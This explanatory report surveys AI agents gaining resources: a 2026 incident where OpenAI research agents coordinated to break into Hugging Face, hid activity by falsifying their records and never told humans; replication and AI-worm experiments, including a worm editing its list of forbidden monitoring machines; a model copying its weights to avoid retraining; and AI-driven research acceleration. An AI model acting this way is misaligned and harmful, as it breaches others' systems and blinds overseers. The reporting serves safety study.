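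Some of the most important steps needed only one agent. A single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read private files there, although it went looking because of a request on the board. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the researchers studied.

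The keys and code the agents left behind may have mattered as much as their work together. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access without having to work out a method themselves.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report explains the attack mainly as cheating, in which the agents tried to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand or obtain the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

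Most agents had several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared machines or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

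An AI model sorted the reasons, and the researchers had no time to check its work carefully. They also say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's summary gives the agents' beliefs about the scorer as one reason they kept going, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Neither account found that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

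The 66 agents that sought machines or credentials in general come closest to what Omohundro predicted. They often collected access in case it helped, without a clear idea of how it would. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and information that might be useful to the group.

Some agents volunteered to end their own runs, which fits Bostrom's theory less well because self-preservation is one of his instrumental goals. His argument can explain why an agent that expects to fail has little reason to keep running, but not why it would care whether other agents pass. Training is a more likely source of this behavior. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and believes this habit spread to situations where the company had not permitted collaboration.

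The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that other agents were attacking, so "We should continue." A few refused to take part. One proposal to email a dataset's owner ended when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

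### Gains that found their way into training

The simple formula given earlier showed how rewarding an agent for results could make it more likely to take things. OpenAI's review of its own training gives some direct evidence of this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced this behavior.

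OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Unlike the model in the OLMo study, OpenAI's agents had long tasks, tools and real opportunities to exceed their authority.

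OpenAI does not claim to have shown that the rewards caused the increase, and it designed the review with hindsight, knowing what sort of behaviour it was looking for. But if its account is right, the distinction between agents acquiring resources and developers changing weights is less firm than it first seemed. An agent took something during training and succeeded because of it, and OpenAI's training process then changed the weights so that later versions were more likely to do the same. What the model learned therefore came partly from resources that agents had taken for themselves.

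### How far to trust the investigation

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not accept payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

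They could not run the research model themselves. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The first sets of records the investigators received, about 285 records, covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit they had about 1,300, which they estimate covered a little over 90%. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, and they would have missed this if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned.

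The records were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The researchers found no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

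These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from counting entries on the board, and Hugging Face and OpenAI each found evidence of the break-in independently. The findings about the agents' motives and how impressive their teamwork was depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

### A warning or a fault that can be fixed

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that capable agents can now get around technical barriers, work together through forbidden channels and do dangerous things that nobody told them to do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt likewise describe the scale and complexity of the incident as unprecedented. On this view, the agents' failure to improve their scores matters little, because they still broke into a real company while pursuing something trivial, and similar agents with a better plan could do more harm.

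The same evidence can support a less alarming conclusion. OpenAI's technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The usual safeguards were off. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

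People also missed chances to stop the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI saw but did not act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue supports both accounts. Staff had already seen the message board, so poor judgement contributed to that day's failure as much as poor detection did.

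Better engineering would probably have prevented this attack, but it is less certain to prevent the next one. OpenAI had already tried to fix the problem once. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July with the known routes closed, and less than two days later agents reached the internet again by a route OpenAI hadn't known about. OpenAI has since separated its systems more thoroughly and expanded its monitoring, but it chose these measures knowing the details of this attack.

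A hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that would attack infrastructure may also be less reassuring when there are so many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack, that is 1,000 agents, and the reduction still leaves 10. If those 10 can pass on what they find, the others would not have to discover it themselves. Keeping agents from communicating may therefore matter as much as making each one better behaved.

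OpenAI's repairs also cover only its own systems. The company expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and whoever runs those models may not monitor them.

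## Agents that copy themselves and run outside any developer's control

The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended throughout on OpenAI, which paid for the computing power that ran their models. Once the company shut down their runs, they could do nothing more. An agent outside any developer's control would have to find its own machines, keep them running and replace the ones it lost.

This agent starts with r = 0 in the notation for added contribution. A model without a computer can't solve any tasks, so C(w, 0) is also zero, and the agent's added contribution is C(w, a), everything it manages to do with what it gathers. The agent's own contribution is a larger share of the total here than in any other case. But developers and their customers already run far more copies of similar models than a runaway agent is likely to. Its activity matters if it does things those other copies wouldn't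 do, or does them where nobody can switch it off.

### What replication requires

The usual name for this ability is *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA). Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a study from METR, defined it as the ability to do four things without human help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
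- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise when a plan is failing and try a different one

The definition does not require an agent to steal its own weights from its developer, because METR wanted a test that would still be informative if somebody else leaked or stole them. Theft is also unnecessary with an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights.

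Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, on 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent had to trick a particular student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a password, but it began by researching a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but they would not rule it out for the next generation of models.

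They also explained that the ability would matter because it makes the consequences harder to bound. A developer can estimate what one agent will do in an afternoon, but it is much harder to put a limit on what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years, especially if the copies can buy more computing power, write themselves better scaffolds or train successors. In November 2024, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, which it called rogue replication.

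### What agents have copied in the laboratory

The most complete test so far comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with a scaffold. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused. Some models refused often, including GPT-5.4, which did so in 46 of 82 runs.

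| Agent's model | Model it installed | Runs | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 13% |
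| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents did not copy themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep these models' weights private, so an agent that uses one sends requests to the company's computers and has no weights to copy. Air and colleagues therefore gave these agents the files of an open-weight model to install instead.

This limits what an escaped agent could gain from a leading model. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, but it left behind Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of runs against the same target. The stronger model's skill would help with the first copy and then be lost, unless the new agents found a way to keep using the company's service.

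Copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once with a single instruction, and it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which they ended the experiment. In separate tests, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, although the targets also changed.

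Air and colleagues used easy targets, each with one simple flaw and no defences. They gave the agents the target's address, but the agents had to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it themselves. A target also needs powerful chips and a lot of storage, which few servers on the open internet have. The researchers think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

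A *computer worm* is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one that partly gets around this obstacle. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single chip. Infected machines with suitable chips run the model, and the other infected machines send their queries to those machines. Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for a week each time. On average, it gained high-level control of 23 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20 (62%). Its longest chain of copies reached a seventh generation.

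Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. This worm devised an attack for each machine. It read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after its model was trained, and exploited them. But the researchers had given every machine a common weakness, and the agents' scaffold made up for much of what the small model didn't know.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. Air and colleagues note that these agents already had access to the machine they were copying to. They also report that success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

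Developers produced nearly all of this improvement. Claude's success rate in Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% in nine months because Anthropic trained better models, and no agent had to improve itself for that to happen.

### Copying that nobody asked for

In all of these tests, researchers told the agents to copy themselves. The results show what agents can do, but not whether an agent would copy itself without being told to, as a means to some other goal.

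*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this risk, but the study is less alarming than its headline result. It put 21 models in charge of an online service running on a cluster of machines. A surge of requests overloaded the service in one scenario, and the agent faced a threat of termination in another. The instructions did not mention copying, but an agent could solve the problem by starting more copies of the service, which ran on the agent's own model. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to start more copies than the task needed.

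The models differed greatly. In ten trials of the overload scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 copies and never exceeded the number needed, while Qwen2.5-72B started 66 and exceeded it every time. Letting a model reason before acting lowered the share of trials with excess copies from 100% to 80% for one Qwen model and from 70% to 50% for another. When the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini stopped making excess copies, but one Qwen model still made them in 70% of trials.

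These agents used an ordinary command to add copies of themselves on machines they had been assigned to manage. They made more copies than the work required, but their operators could easily shut them all down, so this was far from an escape.

Evidence of models trying to leave their developer's machines comes from more contrived situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In AISI's tests, no model tried to replicate spontaneously, even as models became better able to do so.

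Guan's worm tried to edit a list of machines it was forbidden to attack, including machines used for monitoring, according to *adaptive agentic worms are here*, an August 2026 LessWrong post about the experiment. Nobody wanted it to do this, and the researchers' precautions stopped it. The worm's assigned goal was to copy itself, and removing the restriction was a means to that goal, so this was a small instance of agent-driven growth, or at least an attempt at it.

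An agent may not need its own inclination to spread, because a person could release one with instructions to do so. Any later capability gains would still come from the agent, and its creator might have no way to recall it.

### Earning enough to stay running

The simplest argument for worrying about rogue agents is that they could earn enough money to pay for their own copies. Suppose renting a chip costs $1 an hour. An agent must earn at least that much to keep running, and if it reliably earns more, it can save the difference to pay for a second copy. Both can then save for more.

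Let an agent earn e dollars an hour and spend c, and let S be the amount it needs to start another copy. The number of copies doubles in a time of

T = S / (e − c).

If running a copy costs $1 an hour in rent and a new copy needs a week's rent in advance, starting one costs $168. An agent earning $1.10 an hour needs 70 days to pay for a second copy, while one earning $1.50 needs 14. If every copy earns at the same rate and pays for further copies, after a year there would be about 37 copies in the first case and more than 60 million in the second.

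That last number is absurd, because the copies would run out of work and chips long before reaching it, and they would be competing with one another for the same jobs. Even people who take the danger seriously expect the number of copies to level off, but they worry that it might do so at a point where nobody can remove the agents completely.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine what an agent would need to keep itself going in this way. They call an agent *self-sovereign* if it has four properties:

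| Property | What it means | How far agents have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | It works without a person watching each step | Largely met: some of OpenAI's agents worked for days in July 2026 |
| Resource autonomy | It obtains and spends enough to keep itself running | Partly met: a few agents fund themselves by issuing cryptocurrency |
| Persistence | It moves or copies itself, so that no single party can easily stop it | Met only in tests on machines with weak defences |
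| Adaptive capability | It changes its methods and tools when conditions change | Partly met: agents improve their scaffolds when people supply the tests |

The cryptocurrency agents run on Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how they hold their own money, issue tokens to pay their costs and produce successor agents. Some survive and others die out. Special hardware can keep an agent's keys hidden even from the person who launched it, so its owner cannot simply take the money back. But Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents depend on a single source of income, novelty coins, which a change in one platform's rules could end.

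Ordinary work has been harder for agents. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which a leading agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard. Newer agents probably do better, but to make a profit, an agent must also cover the cost of running its model, other software, storage, payment fees and failed attempts.

In one example from Air and colleagues, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They put the cost of renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The agent's income would therefore have roughly covered the cheapest hardware that week, before any other expenses. This is not evidence that an agent could support itself this way for a year.

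Margins are also likely to be thin. Anyone can rent the same chip and run the same open-weight model, so customers have no reason to pay much more than what that costs. A rogue agent might avoid this competition by doing work that legitimate companies refuse, such as fraud. Qu and colleagues warn that even an agent launched for a harmless purpose could drift towards crime if crime paid better.

The news site ITWeb checked the July agents against a slightly different list of conditions and found that they had met none of them: earning revenue, holding funds, buying computing power and replicating to survive. It argues that the only remaining step is procurement, since a company can buy everything an agent would need. That seems right for digital wallets, payment systems and rented servers, but much less convincing for income, because nobody can buy an agent a business that stays profitable.

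### Stealing computing power instead

A worm that runs on stolen machines doesn't need to earn anything, because c in the formula is close to zero for both the worm and the person who released it. But the owners of those machines have a reason to look for the worm, so it survives only if it copies itself faster than people remove it.

Suppose that each copy attacks n machines before somebody shuts it down, and that each attack produces a working copy with probability p. The population grows only if

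n × p > 1.

Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its attempts against Palisade's easy target, so a copy would have to attack at least four machines to produce at least one new copy on average. At the 6% rate that Qwen3.5-122B had reached by the third step, it would have to attack 17. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and the typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report cited by Air and colleagues, so a copy would have time for many more than 17 attempts.

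Suitable machines are scarcer. If only one in 100 of the machines that Qwen3.6-27B attacked had the necessary chips and an easy flaw, p would fall to about 0.33%, and a copy would need more than 300 attempts, which would make it easier to notice. Large file transfers and a new model running on someone's chips can both be detected, though plenty of legitimate activity in data centres looks similar.

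Guan and colleagues did not design their worm to hide. A worm that worked slowly or at night would be harder to notice, but it would also spread more slowly, giving defenders more time. Neither experiment included people trying to remove the agents, so the most important question, whether agents can spread faster than defenders can remove them, remains untested.

### Keeping up with the companies

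In a 2024 debate about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), sceptics accepted that such agents might survive but doubted that they would matter much. They argued that the agents would have to work to evade detection and, to remain important, improve as fast as the leading companies with far less computing power. Agents that grew enough to spend large sums would also have to deceive the police and the banks. The sceptics were discussing agents of around human ability, and accepted that a superintelligent system might manage all this.

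This is the redundancy objection again, applied to agents that have left their developer behind. The arithmetic supports it. Suppose that a group of agents controls 10,000 H100s, chips that many companies use for AI, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the agents train a model for 100 days and get 40% of that speed in practice, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

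By an outside estimate, training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The agents would have completed about 7% of that in 100 days, and would need almost four years to match it. If leading developers kept increasing their training compute 4 to 5 times a year, the agents' 100 days of computation would amount to less than 2% of a leading training run a year after Grok 4.

Even this assumes favourable conditions, because training works best when the chips are close together and have fast connections. Chips scattered across hundreds of hacked or rented servers would do much worse. At the prices Air and colleagues give for H100s, renting 10,000 of them for 100 days would cost roughly $60 million to $96 million, and an agent that found or stole that much money would attract attention.

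The same chips look much more formidable if the agents use them to run copies of an existing model. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, and Qwen3.6-27B fits on one chip with as much memory as an H100.

| Use of 10,000 H100s | What the agents get | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model for 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations | 7% of the estimate for Grok 4 |
| Run Qwen3.5-122B | 5,000 copies | 7 times the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face |
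| Run Qwen3.6-27B | 10,000 copies | 14 times that number |

A running copy of an agent can work from its first hour, whereas a training run is useful only when it is finished, and its value depends on how the new model compares with everyone else's. The copies don't need fast connections to each other, and if someone shuts one down, the rest continue. Over 100 days, 5,000 copies would do nearly 1,400 years of continuous work.

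The comparison with July is limited because OpenAI's agents used a much stronger model than Qwen. A leading model also needs more chips. 10,000 chips would run only 100 copies if each copy needed 100 chips. But agents in this position would gain far more from running models on their chips than from training them.

Rogue agents can also get better weights more easily, by downloading a stronger open-weight model when a company publishes one. An agent could then switch to the new model and keep its notes, tools and instructions. In Palisade's experiment, some agents, most often those using Opus 4.6, chose without prompting to download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on.

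That weakens the claim that rogue agents would have to match the companies' research. They would only have to keep up with the weights that companies publish, and downloading those costs almost nothing. Downloading wouldn't put them ahead of anyone, because every defender can get the same model and the leading companies keep their best weights private. Salib's worry about successors applies here too, though an agent that simply follows its stored instructions might have no such concern.

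When agents copy themselves and run outside any developer's control, agent-driven growth still depends heavily on developer-driven growth. Such an agent finds its own machines and perhaps its own money, but its skill comes from whoever trained its weights.

### If developers slowed down

The sceptics also argued that while a few rogue agents struggled to survive, companies would be deliberately running millions of other copies, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research. If those models had harmful goals, they would already have the access that a rogue agent would have to gain. On this view, ARA is useful mainly as a benchmark, because it is easy to measure and tends to rise along with more dangerous abilities.

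Kinniment and colleagues proposed autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) partly as a benchmark, but they also described what a large population of copies might do, including extortion, bribery and work on biological weapons. Defenders of its importance argued in 2024 that an agent unable to replicate would probably also be unable to do much direct harm outside its developer's control, so a test for ARA could help rule out that danger. Sceptics replied that ARA sets a low bar, because many people can rent a server, whereas the worst scenarios involve expert or superhuman hacking.

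Sceptics of the threat from rogue agents assume that leading developers will keep moving ahead of the agents. The most important objection is that this could change if governments and companies agreed to slow down because their models had become dangerous. Rogue agents would not be party to the agreement. If they could improve themselves even slowly, they would gain on the companies, and this might push the companies to start racing again.

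The sceptics answered that a world able to slow down the companies could also restrict rogue agents, since both need chips. This is partly right, but rogue agents are harder to restrict. A large company has employees, offices and data centres that inspectors can visit, whereas agents might be spread over thousands of rented servers in countries with different laws. Some agents might rent their servers honestly and cause no obvious trouble, and governments might not even try to remove them.

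How much this matters depends on how quickly rogue agents could improve without new weights from the companies. The arithmetic above suggests that training would be slow, but the experiments with Voyager and the Gödel machines suggest that agents could still improve their tools and scaffolds if they had a good way to test the changes. An agreement that also limited the publication of powerful weights would remove their easiest source of improvement, although weights already downloaded would remain in circulation.

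The sceptics are probably right that agents of roughly human ability would not overtake companies that keep developing AI at full speed. Their case is weaker if the companies slow down. Even a modest population of rogue agents could then make people less willing to trust the slowdown, whether or not the agents came close to the companies' best models in ability.

### Doing harm without catching up

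Even if rogue agents could not reach the frontier, they might still do serious harm. Past computer worms are some evidence of this. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted hundreds of thousands of computers within days, including many in Britain's National Health Service. Guan and colleagues put the damage from NotPetya, which spread later that year, at more than $10 billion. Neither worm used AI, and both relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier.

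The post about Guan's experiment makes a similar argument. A worm only has to be good at breaking in, copying itself and staying hidden, and an attacker could easily add a harmful aim, such as deleting data or targeting hospitals. The author also worries about copies that change slightly each time they spread. The versions that spread best would become more common, so the population could get better at spreading even if no single agent understood how. Guan's worm did not do this, and nobody has shown how far this process would go with fixed weights.

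One commenter on the post gave a 20% chance that such worms will appear by the end of 2026, and an 80% chance that people will see them in the wild by the end of 2027. The commenter later admitted misremembering the experiment, which had gone further than they thought, but still expected worms to do about as much damage as conventional attacks, mostly on poorly protected networks.

A sceptic replying in the same exchange forecasts that rogue agents will never control more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models, and that they won't advance the best models or increase the risk to humanity's survival. The sceptic argues that chips that can run the best models are so valuable that their owners will protect them, notice thefts, and use better models for defence than the attackers have. The forecast makes exceptions for cases where the leading companies neglect their own security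 or governments stop them from using their best models to defend everyone else.

Even if the forecast is correct, 1% could be enough for many agents. If the world ran its models on 10 million chips like the H100, 1% would be 100,000 chips, enough to run 50,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B.

The assumption that owners protect valuable chips also looks doubtful after July 2026, when agents got into one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found and stopped them, which supports the sceptics' view that a company would eventually reclaim its machines, although these agents were trying to pass a test rather than stay hidden.

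Better defensive models will help find flaws faster, and may make well-run companies very hard to attack. The benefit to everyone else depends on whether they install the patches. WannaCry spread through machines whose owners had gone months without installing an available patch, and Guan's worm could turn a newly published security warning into an attack during a week-long run. An agent years behind the frontier may still be able to break into a hospital that hasn't updated its computers.

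## AI systems doing AI research inside the companies that build them

A rogue agent can only use weights that other people publish or fail to protect, while an agent working inside an AI company may be helping to produce new ones. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their agents much of the work of improving their models, much as Drexler and Christiano had expected. This is developer-driven growth, because the companies order the improvement and the agents carry it out. It would become agent-driven only if an agent changed the next model in a way that nobody had asked for.

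### What agents do and what people still decide

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write tests to show whether it helps, build the software to run those tests at scale, watch for faults during training, and add the ideas that worked to the main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work from a list by the research organisation Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, the largest category was code. By August, output had grown in every category, with marked rises in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. People at OpenAI continue to set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale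 up, pause or release a system.

Until June, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours than their agents did. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices. Attendance fell at sessions where several teams helped colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

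Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces code faster than people can review it, so review has become the bottleneck.

None of these figures measures research progress. Three agents working for a day may produce less than one person would, or produce a lot of work that nobody needs.

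### What the companies count

Anthropic has tried to measure automation more directly with its R&D Automation Index. As Raj describes it in *AI is now building AI*, the index rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved.

| Level | Meaning | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or above | AI does at least large chunks of the work, under close human direction | Over 90% |
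| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises | 26% (under 1% in February) |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5 a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, grouped under 542 headings. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the index would be too high. A constant bias would affect the trend less, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by grading alone.

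In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

The agent needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of its successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agent may still save a lot of time, since a researcher who spends 20 minutes correcting it may avoid an afternoon's work. But its success on these tasks is partly due to the researcher's help.

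People also disagree about whether agents are getting better at this work. OpenAI reports that success rates on its researchers' requests generally rose between January and July, although an AI system classified the cases and OpenAI left out uncertain ones. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement.

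Agents can also finish a task without doing good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but they are consistent with OpenAI's account, in which agents write code and run experiments while people decide what is worth doing and whether it worked.

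### How far 26% could speed things up

Anthropic's figure of 26% sounds as if it should translate into a speed-up, and there is a simple way to put a ceiling on one. Suppose AI removes all the human time from a share f of the work and leaves the rest exactly as it was. The work then takes 1 − f of the time it used to, so the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f).

If AI removes 26% of the work (f = 0.26), the pace rises by a factor of about 1.35. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the work. Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cited when it found that code review had become its bottleneck.

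More generally, if different parts of the work speed up by different amounts, the new total time is the sum of the times each part now takes. The cases below are invented, except for the 26% and 90% figures, which come from the index.

| Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| The 26% that Claude leads takes a quarter of its old time, and the rest is unchanged | 1.24 |
| The 26% takes no time, and the rest is unchanged | 1.35 |
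| The 26% takes no time, the next 64% goes 1.6 times as fast, and the last 10% is unchanged | 2.00 |

The last row shows why the ceiling of 1.35 does not rule out a doubling at Anthropic. Claude also collaborates on most of the work it doesn't lead, and a modest gain there would be enough to reach a doubling.

The ceiling is also calculated as if the 26% were a share of time, which it isn't. Anthropic started from a list of tasks, and one task may take ten minutes while another takes a month. If Claude tends to lead the short ones, those tasks may have filled much less than 26% of the staff's hours. Someone also has to write the request and supervise, so a task that Claude leads always takes some human time.

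The formula leaves out other things that could make the true figure lower or higher. Writing code faster doesn't shorten the training run that uses it, and if the next experiment has to wait a week for chips, finishing the analysis of the last one early saves no time. On the other hand, the formula is based on researchers doing the same mix of work as before, whereas people usually do more of a task once it takes less time. A team that can write code eight times as fast may try experiments that it wouldn't have bothered with before.

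The size of that last effect depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. Suppose coding takes a third of researchers' time and becomes eight times as fast. If each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.4. Economists often use a more flexible assumption. In this example, it would mean that output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code would double output.

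METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several economic models of this sort to Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when machines write most of the code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

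### How much faster Anthropic has become

Until this autumn, Anthropic held that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. Its public report in August said the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2", but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained two-fold acceleration due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the system card's estimate as at least 1.5 times.

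The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

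Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three recent models that Anthropic has not released, which is one reason outsiders hadn't seen such a clear change.

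The result depends on how METR calculated it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower estimate. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

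The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Combined with METR's central guess that the pace has doubled, this implies that AI alone has raised it by a factor of about 1.8. That is slightly less than a doubling, but the uncertainty in these guesses is much larger than the difference.

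Staff give far higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research showing that people judge such gains badly. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the overall pace could still have only doubled, as it would if 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest went no faster.

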